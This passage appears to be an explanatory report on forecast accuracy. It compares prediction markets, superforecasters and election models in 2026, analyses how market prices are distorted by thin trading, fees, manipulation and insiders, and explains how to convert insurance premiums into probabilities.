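Scores on different questions aren't comparable because the last term of the formula depends on how often the events happen. It is 0.25 when half of them happen, but only about 0.013 for the rare hurricanes in Hawaii. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* reports a Brier score of 0.025 for Polymarket a day before questions closed, against about 0.15 to 0.20 for superforecasters on geopolitical questions. The market's score is at least six times better, but the superforecasters had harder questions,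 so the comparison means very little, as the paper's author warns.

In a 2026 report, Servan-Schreiber tries to correct for this problem. Hypermind is a play-money site where everyone starts with the same amount and nobody is given more later, so bad forecasters lose their influence. It has paid its best traders €72,000 over 12 years. Servan-Schreiber compared Hypermind's 1,141 finished markets with 259 from Polymarket and 183 from Kalshi on subjects of general interest, then recalculated Polymarket's and Kalshi's scores as if they had covered Hypermind's mix of topics.

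| Platform | Money | Brier score, own topics | Brier score, Hypermind's topics | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | Play | 0.119 | 0.119 | 1.8 points |
| Polymarket | Real | 0.165 | 0.155 | 2.0 points |
| Kalshi | Real | 0.199 | 0.151 | 1.6 points |

Changing only the mix of topics improves Kalshi's Brier score by about a quarter. The remaining gap may also be partly due to differences in the questions, since matching broad topics doesn't match the questions within them.

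Hypermind's score also benefits slightly from markets with several outcomes. Someone who gives each of five candidates a 20% chance scores 0.16 per candidate, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to a yes-or-no question. But this can't explain the whole gap, because Hypermind's two-outcome markets score about 0.125 when averaged over their full lives. The platforms also differ in the years they cover, how they word their questions and how long the questions run. Servan-Schreiber concludes only that Hypermind's accuracy is very likely in the same range as that of the real-money markets, which seems right.

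### Forecasts of the same events in 2026

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the research project, sells superforecasters' predictions and has compared them with Polymarket's on matched questions. Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* covers 25 interest-rate decisions by four central banks. The superforecasters were more accurate on 76% of days, with an average Brier score of 0.135 against Polymarket's 0.159. When each meeting counts equally, the scores are 0.102 and 0.126.

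The daily comparison contains 1,756 forecasts of only 25 decisions. If the superforecasters are slightly closer to the right answer for two months before one meeting, that counts as about 60 wins. Averaging by meeting is fairer, and the superforecasters still do better, but 25 decisions are a small sample.

The company's second test covers 16 Senate races in the November 2026 midterm elections. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket on the day before the vote. Good Judgment calculated these scores on the assumption that the Democrat Mary Peltola would win Alaska, which was still undecided. Lars Hanson's *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (2026) reports that the Associated Press called the race for her on 17 November, so the scores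 need no correction.

A good part of that gap comes from Iowa, where the Democrat Josh Turek won after the superforecasters gave him 52% and Polymarket gave him 43%. If he had lost and nothing else had changed, the average gap would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. The superforecasters were also more confident than Polymarket in the winning Democrats in Ohio, Michigan, Kansas and South Carolina. National swings affect many races at once, so these five successes are not independent. In a better year for Republicans, the same lean toward Democrats could have made the superforecasters look worse.

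This problem is extreme in forecasts of who would control Congress. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) reports that Morris's statistical model beat Kalshi in both chambers on all 95 days from August to the election. But each chamber has only one outcome, so anyone who had forecast Democratic victories with certainty every day would have beaten both the model and Kalshi.

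In Morris's final figures for the Senate, the Silver Bulletin model gave Democrats an 82% chance of winning the chamber, his own model gave 79%, Polymarket gave 76% and Kalshi 75.5%, while *The Economist* put their chance at about even. The forecasters without betting money disagreed with each other far more than the best of them disagreed with the markets. A reader who knew only that a forecast came from a model rather than a market would have known very little about its accuracy.

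The *New York Times* compared forecasts for individual races over the last 90 days of the campaign. Markets did no better than election forecasts for most of that time, according to the passage quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). They did better near the end, as polls and forecasts became stale. Morris (2026) concedes in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* that markets beat his model on individual races in the final days. Williams (2026) reports in *Prediction markets vs. polls* that markets also did well against late polls at identifying the winners of several key races. That is an easier test for markets, because traders can read the polls before they bet.

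In earlier elections, by contrast, market prices improved forecasts more when the election was further away. Rossbach (2026), in *When Do Prediction Markets Improve Election Forecasts?*, averaged market prices with a statistical model's forecasts for Senate and governor races in 2022 and 2024. Averaging cut the model's Brier score by 28% in both years at 90 days before the election, and by 5% in 2022 and 14% in 2024 at 30 days. On the last day, it made the forecast worse in 2022 and hardly changed it in 2024. The early benefit was larger in competitive races and in races with few polls.

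Rossbach and the *Times* disagree partly because they asked different questions. Averaging a market price with a model's forecast can improve accuracy even if the price is no more accurate than the model. Suppose Democrats win two races, which the model put at 60% and 80% and the market at 80% and 60%. Both have a Brier score of 0.10, but their average is 70% for each race and scores 0.09. Rossbach's question is more relevant to anyone who has to combine sources, because a source deserves some weight if its errors differ from other sources' errors, even when it isn't the most accurate.

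The strongest recent evidence that real money improves forecasts comes from weather markets. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, compared five years of Kalshi prices for seven American cities with public forecasts. After one hour of trading, the market's typical error was about 10% smaller than that of the best public forecast, the National Blend of Models. The market was more accurate in six of the seven cities. From one update to the next, the Blend also moved four times as far towards the market as the market moved towards the Blend.

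Traders could get this result without understanding the atmosphere better than meteorologists do. They can read and combine every public forecast, while the Blend updates only at intervals, and they have a financial incentive to do so quickly. Tomorrow's temperature is also nearly ideal for betting, since the question repeats every day and traders learn the answer almost at once.

People with nothing at stake can also learn from markets. Superforecasters, for example, can check Polymarket before they answer. *The copier line* describes how ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability, gives its forecasters a recent market price with each question that comes from a market. A forecaster who repeats that price gets its accuracy without risking any money. When other forecasters do as well as markets, the comparison may therefore understate what money contributes.

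### When the tester sells one of the methods

Many of these comparisons come from people with a financial interest in the results. Emile Servan-Schreiber was chief executive of NewsFutures when he published the football study, and his current company is Hypermind. Good Judgment sells subscriptions to the forecasts that beat Polymarket, and Morris sells election forecasts. Companies that run prediction markets have a similar interest. Polymarket's chief executive had called his platform "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now," and Karvetski was responding to him.

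A language model should not discount the scores themselves by much. Anyone can check who won Iowa, and a false Brier score would embarrass its publisher if a rival recalculated it. Hypermind has published its trading data. Good Judgment gave its scores for both possible results in Alaska before anyone knew the winner, and it named the races where Polymarket's forecast was closer.

Sellers have more freedom to choose what to compare and whether to publish. If two methods are equally good, a company that runs four independent comparisons has a 94% chance of winning at least one, which it can then advertise. There is no evidence that Good Judgment did this, but two published wins aren't enough to rule it out. The company had also already advertised its success on the subject of central banks.

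Good Judgment's results are therefore good evidence that its forecasters did better on these 25 meetings and 16 races, but weaker evidence that they would do better on a new subject. The 2017 experiment came out of the same project as the company, but it deserves more confidence because random assignment limits a researcher's ability to choose favourable cases. The *Times*, which had no method of its own to sell, also found that markets had no advantage for most of the campaign.

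### What money adds

Rewards could make forecasts more accurate by encouraging candour and effort, by affecting who chooses to speak, and, in a market, by combining opinions into a price. The comparisons suggest that forecasters can get much of this benefit without risking money. Scored polls give people a reason to be honest, past scores identify who is good, and a formula can combine their answers about as well as a market price does.

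Money is harder to replace as a reason to put in effort. The results that favour real money come mostly from settings where people had to find or process information that wasn't already in a widely available number. Prizes can pay for some of that work, and Hypermind's have averaged only €6,000 a year. But its traders, like those on NewsFutures, could also use information that other people had been paid to find.

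Decker tried to measure directly what extra money does. Comparing large markets with small ones doesn't isolate this effect, because people bet more on questions that interest them, and those may be easier or harder to predict. He instead used the more or less random changes in traders' money that come from winning or losing other bets. Suppose two Polymarket traders take opposite sides of an election that the market puts at 50%. One also bets on New York weather, the other on basketball. The winner tends to put some of the winnings into familiar markets, so the election result determines whether weather or basketball gets extra money. Decker found that this money changed neither prices nor accuracy in the short run.

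That result concerns more money in a market that already has some, so it can't show what would happen with none. Decker also thinks the prospect of a larger market may still lead traders to invest in better methods. The amount at stake matters less if most of the money comes from people with no useful information. *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (Direct Message News, 2026) reports that about 3% of traders produce the accuracy, while the majority pay for it through their losses. If that is right, real money matters partly because the losses of uninformed traders give informed traders a reason to take part.

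For an assistant, this supports a modest preference for a real-money price over a play-money price on the same question, mainly on subjects that few people have researched. It gives no general reason to prefer a price to the well-combined forecasts of people with good records. The evidence about individuals is even thinner, because these studies compare crowds and none tests whether a single commentator's forecasts improve when she has more to lose.

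## How prediction-market prices go wrong

A trader who buys a contract at 80 cents loses that money if the event doesn't happen, so traders have about as clear a stake in accuracy as any source can. But the price is only the point where buying and selling balance, and that depends on more than what traders believe about the event.

### The election misses of 2026

Polymarket and Kalshi both gave Flávio Bolsonaro about an 80% chance of winning Brazil's presidential runoff on 25 October 2026, but he lost to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. In August they had given Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, which she lost by less than half a percentage point, according to *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Two favourites at about 75% had lost earlier in the year, one in Los Angeles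 and one in Kentucky. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026), also included Serbia among these misses.

Luana Lopes Lara, one of Kalshi's founders, replied that "5% is not 0%." The Irish Times' *Lula's shock election victory in Brazil does not prove betting markets failed* (2026) also defends the Brazilian odds. This defence is sound but limited. Some favourites will lose even if the odds are well calibrated, and journalists will write about those losses, so we can't judge calibration without also knowing how many favourites won. Most favourites won in the American midterms a week later, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026), although the Democrat Annie Andrews won an upset in South Carolina. The exchanges also choose which examples to show, as when Polymarket deleted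 a post that had advertised Hong's 96% chance.

A more useful test is whether a price was reasonable given what people knew at the time, and Brazil looks worse on that test. Zhang's *$130 Billion in Wealth Evaporates in a Day*, drawing on a column by Bloomberg's Jonathan Levin, cites a poll published the day before the vote that had Bolsonaro ahead by 50.5% to 49.5%, with a margin of error of two points, and another poll that week that had the candidates level. If sampling error were the only problem with these polls, the first would imply a 69% chance for Bolsonaro and the second 50%. To get to 80%, traders had to assume that the polls understated his support. Many Brazilian observers assumed the same, so the guess wasn't silly, but people could make it without a market.

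### Few traders and little money

Bolsonaro's price rose from about 64% to 80% between the two rounds of voting, while less than $32 million changed hands on Polymarket. Total trading in the contract was about $249 million, compared with $3.7 billion for the 2024 American presidential election. Brazil's finance ministry had blocked both exchanges in April, so almost everyone who moved the price in those weeks was outside the country.

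Most markets are far smaller than this one. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) reports that the median Kalshi market had 47 trades in total. Asterisk (2026) reports that Kalshi's weekly COVID markets attracted an average of $8,000 each. In one of them, traders put a 3% chance on German cases passing 35,000 in a week of December 2021, a week before the Omicron variant hit. Cases did pass 35,000.

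In a market this thin, nobody may be willing to trade at the displayed price. Exchanges and researchers often use the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. If those offers are 20 cents and 60 cents, the page shows 40%, but the offers only support an estimate of somewhere between 20% and 60%.

High trading volume doesn't guarantee an accurate price either. Asterisk compared markets on the same exchange and found that heavier trading was associated with better accuracy in markets that lasted 90 days or more, but found no significant relationship in shorter ones. One possible reason is that the busiest short markets are about entertaining subjects and attract people who know little. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* put sport at 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, and found $686,000 bet on how often Elon Musk would tweet in a week.

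People who bet for fun or out of loyalty don't necessarily distort a price if better-informed traders can bet against them. In Brazil, the voters who might have done so had lost access. Musk, a long-standing supporter of the Bolsonaro family, had also shared a post about Bolsonaro's Polymarket odds in September, which may have brought in more money on Bolsonaro.

### Fees, waiting and extreme prices

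Kalshi's published fee is 7 cents × p(1 − p) per contract, or 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents. A trader who thinks the true chance is 51% would lose money by correcting that price, so the error stays. These errors are small, and Le found that fees were too similar across subjects to explain why some subjects have much worse prices than others.

Traders can lose more in interest while waiting for a contract to pay out than they pay in fees. Suppose an event is certain not to happen this year, and a savings account pays 4%. If the exchange pays no interest, a "no" contract that pays $1 in a year is worth only 96 cents today. Nobody gains by bidding more than that, so "yes" can start the year at 4 cents and fall gradually, to about 2 cents with six months left. It would be a mistake to read the first price as a 4% chance, because it reflects only the interest that buyers of "no" would give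 up.

A difference of four percentage points matters much more when the price is near zero than when it is near 50%. Kalshi's contracts trade between 1 and 99 cents, so a contract on an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance can't trade below ten times the event's true probability. An assistant that uses the market price to estimate the chance of a rare disaster could therefore overstate it tenfold, even if the exchange is very well calibrated overall.

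### Calibration by subject

Researchers have long known that betting prices tend to be too high for longshots and too low for favourites. Le measured how this varies by subject and by time to settlement, using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. For each combination, the analysis estimates a power *b* that converts the odds implied by the price into the odds at which events actually happened:

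true odds = (odds implied by the price)^b

A price can be corrected by raising the odds it implies to a power, *b*. (The full formula has another term for a general lean towards "yes" or "no".) The price needs no correction if *b* is 1, and prices are too close to 50% if *b* is above 1. For Kalshi's political contracts between two days and a week before settlement, *b* was 1.83. A price of 70 cents implies odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Raising 2.33 to the power 1.83 gives odds of about 4.7, which is a probability of about 83%.

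Le's other estimates of *b* give these corrected probabilities for a 70-cent contract on Kalshi:

| Subject | 3–6 hours before settlement | 2 days to a week | More than a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 75% | 83% | 81% |
| Sport | 68% | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Finance | 71% | 71% | 73% |
| Weather | 65% | 73% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 70% | 71% | 69% |

Weather prices are too extreme in the last hours before settlement, perhaps because traders overreact to the latest forecast. Political prices are too cautious at almost every horizon. They are also too cautious on Polymarket, where *b* averaged 1.45 for politics and 1.06 for both sport and cryptocurrency.

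Political prices nevertheless had the best Brier score of the six subjects on Kalshi, 0.119 against 0.156 to 0.185 for the others. They had by far the largest calibration error, but their resolution more than offset it. Traders were good at telling likely winners from likely losers but were underconfident.

One of Le's results counts against the idea that a bigger stake makes a better source. In Kalshi's political markets, *b* was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract, so the prices of the large trades needed more correction. On Polymarket the gap was smaller and could be due to chance.

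An assistant that applied these corrections automatically would make some errors worse. For a political price a day or two before settlement, the correction would have turned Bolsonaro's 80% into about 89% and Hong's 95% into 99%, and both prices were already misses. The estimates are also noisier than the number of trades suggests, and Le attributes roughly half of the variation in *b* to estimation error. Some of the strongest evidence that prices are too close to 50% comes from contracts on the Electoral College. The exchanges' favourites won every state in 2024, and one good night for favourites can look like dozens of separate successes. That can't fully explain the pattern, because contracts on governors and on New York's mayor show it too.

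### When the contract asks a different question

On the day Israel voted, Kalshi gave Gadi Eizenkot a 44% chance of becoming the next prime minister and Polymarket gave him 55%, as Petrov (2026) reported in *Israel Election Odds Split on Vote Day*. A trader could have bought "yes" on Kalshi for about 44 cents and "no" on Polymarket for about 45. One of the two contracts would pay $1, so she would have made about 11 cents before fees whoever became prime minister.

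That works only if both contracts settle on the same facts. A gap this wide can last only if the terms differ in a way that worries traders or something stops them from using both exchanges. Neither price can then be taken as the view of traders as a whole.

The *Journal* wrote that traders appeared to have got Israel wrong as well. Israelinfo's *Millions of Dollars Overnight* (2026) reports that Polymarket's odds had favoured Eizenkot over Benjamin Netanyahu by 56% to 27.5%, but reversed when exit polls put Netanyahu ahead. However, the contract was on who would become prime minister, which depends on coalition talks. Mason's *Netanyahu Exit Odds Jump to 56% by Mid-2027* (2026) reports that on 6 November Israel's president was still deciding whom to ask to form a government, so it was too early to count the contract as a miss.

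Sometimes a contract sounds like the user's question but measures something else. Kalshi's "Best AIs this week?" settles on the rankings of Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. Asterisk points out that AI experts don't consider this a credible measure. An assistant that used the price to tell a company which model to buy would be relying on a forecast of how Arena's voters will rank the models.

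A contract's exact terms matter most when a result is in dispute. Polymarket's contract on the Brazilian election, as reproduced on Struct's *brazil presidential election* page, pays according to "a consensus of credible reporting" and falls back on the electoral court's official results. If the result isn't known by 30 June 2027, it pays out on "Other". Wording like this gives bettors a reason to pressure journalists, because a payout can depend on how a newspaper phrases a story.

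### What it costs to move a price

Some traders want to change what other people believe. A candidate's supporters might buy her contract to make her look likely to win. This manipulation is worthwhile when traders stand to gain more from persuading others than they expect to lose on the bet.

We can work out that loss for Manifold, where traders deal with an automated market maker instead of with each other. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) sets out the market maker's pricing rule. The market maker holds a pile of "yes" shares and a pile of "no" shares, and the price of "yes" is the number of "no" shares divided by the total. A trader who spends $106 on "yes" adds 106 shares to each pile, then takes out "yes" shares until the product of the two piles is the same as before the trade.

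Suppose the piles of "yes" and "no" shares start with 1,000 each, so the price of "yes" is 50%. After the trader buys 201 "yes" shares, the piles hold about 905 "yes" shares and 1,106 "no" shares, and the price is 55%.

If the true chance is 50%, the shares the trader bought for $106 are worth $100.50 on average, so the trader expects to lose only about $5. A trader who moves the price by ten points spends $225 and loses about $21 on average. A trader who moves it by 30 points spends $1,000 and loses $250 on average.

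For modest moves, the expected loss is roughly $2,000 times the square of the distance. This has the same form as the penalty on a slanted forecast, k(q − p)², except that k now depends on how much money is in the market. A small slant therefore again costs almost nothing. If a campaign values each percentage point at $4, it does best by pushing the price up about ten points, which gives it $40 of publicity for an expected loss of $21.

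Polymarket and Kalshi match buyers with sellers, so the cost of moving a price depends on how many offers are waiting near the current one. When there are few offers, moving the price can cost little.

### Whether other traders undo it

The standard reply is that other traders can profit by correcting a manipulated price. In our example, a trader who knows that the chance is 50% can spend $95 on 201 "no" shares. This returns the price to 50% and earns her an expected profit of $5, the same amount the manipulator expects to lose. To keep the price at 55%, the manipulator has to pay again each time someone corrects it.

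Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested the reply in a laboratory market in 2006, giving some traders a reason to distort the price. The other traders compensated by changing the prices they were willing to accept, and the market stayed as accurate as before. But laboratory markets are a favourable setting for this reply. As Rasooly and Rozzi observe, the traders are typically students betting on abstract matters such as the number of balls in an urn.

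Rasooly and Rozzi ran an experiment on 817 live Manifold markets. In each market, they randomly chose to place a bet that raised the price by five points, place one that lowered it by five points, or do nothing. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days. Other traders partly reversed these price changes, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. It faded more in markets with more traders and in those with a counterpart on another platform, where people could check another price.

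Most of these markets used play money, though winnings could go to charity. A follow-up using a currency that traders could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results. An earlier experimenter placed large bets on racehorses, and their effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. But a race soon settles which horse wins, bettors judge similar races every day, and the experimenter cancelled the bets before the race.

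Manipulated prices probably last because traders learn from prices. A trader who sees 55% where she expected 50% can't tell whether the buyer was a fool or knew more than she does, and a five-point difference is small enough to look plausible. In a small market, informed traders also earn very little by correcting a manipulated price. Few people will spend an afternoon researching a question for an expected profit of $5, so traders are least likely to correct manipulation in the markets where it costs the least.

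### Inside information

According to Zhang, American prosecutors have accused a soldier of using classified information to bet on Polymarket about the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president. They have also accused a software engineer at Alphabet, Google's parent company, of using internal data to bet on Google's list of the year's top searches.

For someone who only wants an accurate forecast, insiders are the best traders a market can have. A soldier who knows that a raid is coming pushes the price towards the truth before anyone else could. (He also tips off the target, which is one reason to ban such bets.)

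Some insiders can change the outcome they bet on. An official who decides when to publish a report could bet that it will appear before June and then speed up its release. The price would still be accurate, but the market would have changed the event it was meant to predict.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) documents a version of this that needs no inside position. Polymarket offered very short-term bets on the price of assets such as bitcoin at a particular moment. Traders who held these bets bought or sold the asset itself just before settlement, to push its price to the side that paid them. That cost the other bettors money and made the asset's price less informative. Polymarket announced a change to its settlement method on 30 July 2026, two weeks after Bloomberg covered the research.

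Insiders also make ordinary manipulation easier. If traders know that soldiers and engineers sometimes bet on what they have seen at work, a large anonymous purchase looks like a bet on inside information, and they follow it instead of betting against it.

### When news outlets and chatbots quote the price

A manipulator gains more when more people see the price. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) reports that Polymarket has an exclusive arrangement with Dow Jones that covers the *Wall Street Journal*, *Barron's* and MarketWatch, and that rival exchanges have deals with CNN, CNBC and Fox. ChatGPT has shown Kalshi's World Cup odds, and Kalshi and Polymarket have both announced partnerships with AI companies.

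Ibrahim and Zaki matched 173.7 million Polymarket trades from 2024 and 2025 with news articles that quoted the odds. They found 44,976 price jumps of at least five points during bursts of one-sided trading. In the days after a jump, journalists cited that market about 33% more often than usual. This doesn't prove that the jumps caused the coverage, since news could easily cause both. A market's existing prominence mattered much more than how far its price had moved.

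They also estimated how much a manipulator would have to spend to get a manipulated price into the news, by dividing the cost of a five-point move by the share of such moves that journalists cited within a week. The estimate was between $0.7 million and $1 million for both obscure and prominent markets, because journalists rarely cite the markets that are cheap to move.

These figures are the total put into the trades, and the manipulator can expect to get most of it back. In the worked example, pushing the price five points lost about a twentieth of the outlay on average. If the same ratio held on Polymarket and other traders didn't push the price back, a citation would cost closer to $50,000 than $1 million, which a presidential campaign could easily afford.

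A manipulated price can mislead an assistant even if the market is accurate at settlement. The price may recover by Thursday, but an article that quoted it on Tuesday stays online, and an assistant may find it months later. An assistant might also read the market page and three articles that quote it, and count one price as four sources that agree.

Journalists ignore most small markets, so there is now little point in manipulating one. AI products could change that, because an assistant that looks for a market on whatever its user asks about will quote small ones too. A few hundred dollars might then be enough to change the assistant's answer. This is a prediction about chatbots, and it can't be tested with Ibrahim and Zaki's data because they studied only news articles.

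Investors also respond to these prices. Levin thinks that many of them treated Bolsonaro's odds as a guide to what Brazilian shares were worth. The shares gained about $130 billion in the weeks before the runoff and lost it when trading reopened, although investors may have made the same mistake as the bettors without relying on the odds. Some of Bolsonaro's supporters may also have stayed at home because the odds convinced them he was certain to win, in which case the odds contributed to his defeat.

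Before relying on a price, an assistant or a reader should check:

- which fact settles the contract, by what date, and who reports it;
- the best offers to buy and to sell, and how much money it would take to move the price by five points;
- whether people close to the event are allowed to trade;
- how long the contract has left to run, and how well calibrated that subject has been at that distance;
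- whether another exchange, a poll or a scored forecast gives a similar number;
- whether the price has jumped recently without any news, and who would gain from seeing it quoted.

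## What insurers' prices and regulators' internal data can show

An insurer that charges too little for cover loses money on claims, so it has a financial reason to estimate risk accurately, as a trader on Polymarket does. But a premium isn't a probability, because it has to cover losses of many sizes and the costs of running the company. An assistant using a premium as evidence has to subtract those running costs first.

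### From a premium to a probability

The largest part of a premium is usually the expected loss, which is what the insurer expects to pay in claims on an average policy of that kind. The insurer adds its expenses, such as commissions and salaries, and a return for the investors who supply the capital it holds in reserve for bad years. It also adds a margin in case it has misjudged the expected loss.

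Suppose a policy costs $1,200 a year and pays $100,000 if a building burns down. Dividing one number by the other gives 1.2%. But if the insurer pays out 60% of its premiums in claims, the expected loss is only $720:

chance of a total loss = (premium × share paid in claims) / cover = (1,200 × 0.60) / 100,000 = 0.72%

The other $480 might be $300 for expenses, $120 for capital and $60 for uncertainty. Someone who reads the premium as a 1.2% chance of a loss overstates the risk by two thirds.

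This calculation assumes that every claim is for a total loss. If the average claim is $25,000, the same $720 implies a 2.9% chance of a claim each year. In that case, 1.2% overstates the chance of a fire that destroys the building and understates the chance of a fire of any size.

The share of premiums paid in claims also varies between insurers. *When Insurers Exit* (Sastry, Sen and Tenekedjieva, 2024) reports averages of 76% and 83% for two groups of home insurers in Florida. At those rates, a premium of $1,200 would imply a 0.91% or a 1.00% chance of total loss. A share from a few years without a major hurricane is also a poor guide to what the insurer expects to pay in the long run.

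The price of war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz is harder to convert into an estimate of danger. It rose twentyfold during the war. Insurers thought the danger had also risen twentyfold if they expected to pay out the same share of premiums as before, but only tenfold if that share fell from 60% to 30% because they had become much less sure of the risk. The price alone can't distinguish these two cases.

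### What insurers charge when experts disagree

The margin for uncertainty can be much larger than $60. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) describes surveys in which insurance professionals priced hypothetical risks. The best estimate of the probability of a loss was the same in every version, but in some versions all experts agreed on it and in others they disagreed widely. Economists call this kind of disagreement ambiguity. The size of the loss was either known or uncertain.

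Underwriters at 43 companies priced a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, so the expected loss was always $10,000. The instructions told them to leave out expenses and profit. Their average answers imply these premiums:

| Risk | Probability and loss both known | Experts disagree about the probability | Size of the loss uncertain | Both problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | $15,900 | $24,400 | $17,900 | $27,000 |
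| Earthquake | $19,600 | $23,300 | $23,800 | $29,400 |
| Leaking underground tank | $17,500 | $27,000 | $24,400 | $32,300 |

Underwriters charged well above the expected loss even when they knew both the probability and the loss. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that the underwriters may have been thinking about the other risks their company carried. When both the probability and the loss were uncertain, the premium for the tank nearly doubled. A reader who knew that this premium excluded expenses would still infer a 3.2% chance of a leak, when the underwriters' best estimate was 1%.

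Ambiguity matters most when many losses could happen together. In another survey, actuaries priced a warranty on a $100 computer repair, with 100,000 warranties sold and a 1% chance that the part would fail. If the parts failed independently, the median price was $1.05 with a known probability and $2 with an ambiguous one. If either all of the parts failed or none did, the median was $1.22 with a known probability but about $11 with an ambiguous one. A price of $11 would be fair only if the chance of failure were 11%.

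Ambiguity also matters most for rare events. In the warranty survey, when parts failed independently, actuaries facing ambiguity charged 1.25 times the expected loss for a 10% chance of failure, twice the expected loss for a 1% chance, and five times for a 0.1% chance. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1989) reported the same pattern in earlier experiments. Like market prices near zero, premiums are therefore least reliable for rare disasters, the events on which people most want insurers' opinions.

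Several people at an insurer may add a margin for the same doubt. One actuary who priced a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss started with the expected loss of $1,000, multiplied it by 100/70 and rounded up to $1,450. If an underwriter mistook the unrounded $1,429 for the expected loss and applied the same factor again, the premium would be about $2,040. Kunreuther and colleagues recommend that actuaries tell underwriters what margin they have already added.

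The multiples are too uncertain to use as corrections because these surveys are old, between 14 and 22 actuaries answered each version of the warranty question, and nobody lost a customer by quoting too high a price. But the direction is the same across actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers).

A high price under ambiguity isn't necessarily a mistake. *Ambiguity and insurance* models an insurer that maximises profit while keeping its chance of ruin low. If estimates of that chance vary widely, the insurer may have to hold more capital and pass the cost on to its customers. It could therefore charge several times the expected loss even if its best estimate were accurate.

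Insurers also have a reason to exaggerate when they write to regulators. In many American states, an insurer has to justify a price increase to the state before charging it, so it gains if officials expect high losses. But if it exaggerates likely losses when quoting a price to a customer, it can lose the sale. An assistant should therefore trust an insurer's price more than the arguments in its request to raise it.

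### Cheap cover from weak insurers

Competition pushes premiums the other way. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurers entering a new market may charge less to win customers and collect data on losses. An insurer with little capital may also charge too little because its owners can't lose more than they put in. Losses beyond that amount give them no more reason to price accurately, even though errors about such losses do the most damage. If they have invested $10 million, they lose $10 million whether a hurricane brings claims of $50 million or $500 million.

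This seems to have happened in Florida. As established insurers cancelled policies in risky areas, new ones took their place, most of them with financial ratings from a small agency called Demotech. The new insurers had almost no customers in the early 1990s and over half of the market by 2018. Sastry and colleagues found that they were about a tenth of the size of traditional insurers and had 57% less capital relative to what regulators required for their risks. From 2009 to 2022, 19% of the new insurers became insolvent, while none of the traditional ones did.

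Adjusted for risk, the new insurers' premiums were about $38 lower per $100,000 of cover. That is a 3% discount on a $1,200 premium. A customer comparing quotes would hardly notice it, and couldn't have inferred from it that one company was far more likely to fail.

The ratings were no better guide. Insurers pay for them and need good ones because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies, accept only homes insured by companies with high enough ratings. In the researchers' sample, 99.7% of Demotech's ratings were A or above, according to Claims Journal. Demotech estimated that companies with such ratings had a 2% to 10% chance of failing within ten years. The actual failures were counted over 14 years, but if they were spread evenly, about 14% of companies would have failed in ten years. Sastry and colleagues also worked out how AM Best, an older agency, turns insurers' accounts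 into ratings. By that standard, about 67% of the Demotech insurers would not have met Freddie Mac's requirement, and 21% would not have met Fannie Mae's.

Mortgage lenders seem to have known which insurers were weak. After Hurricane Irma in 2017, Sastry and colleagues compared loans just below the size limit for sale to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with loans just above it, which lenders usually had to keep. In places that became more dependent on fragile insurers, lenders turned down about two percentage points more of the larger loans, but did not become stricter about loans they could sell. This is good evidence for the first premise because the same lenders, in the same places and with similar borrowers, checked the insurer only when they stood to lose money. However, it doesn't show that they would have shared their doubts with anyone who asked.

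Large insurers can make the same kind of error. According to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, insurers that covered mortgage derivatives before the 2008 crisis did not understand them, and governments had to bail out some of these insurers.

An insurer's decision to leave a market is also ambiguous evidence. When an insurer fails, the remaining insurers in the state have to help pay its customers' claims through a guaranty fund. *Insurance Guaranty Funds* (Abramson, Sastry and colleagues, 2025) found that financially sound insurers sell less cover in states with failures, partly to keep these payments down. They may therefore be withdrawing more because their competitors are weak than because houses are in danger.

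### What it means when insurers refuse to cover AI

Until recently, ordinary business insurance covered harm caused by AI because the policies didn't mention AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026, ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. By mid-2026, filings in 49 states contained 2,369 records of such exclusions (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). The insurers that had filed included Chubb, Travelers and AIG.

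If a user asks whether these exclusions show that AI is dangerous, an assistant could point out that an insurer that knows a risk is high can charge a high premium instead of refusing cover. The reinsurers whom Kunreuther and colleagues interviewed would probably offer cover at a higher price if experts disagreed about a probability or the risk was unfamiliar. They tended to refuse at any price if they suspected that they were missing an important fact or couldn't tell how good their information was, because they were afraid of selling mainly to customers who knew they were bad risks.

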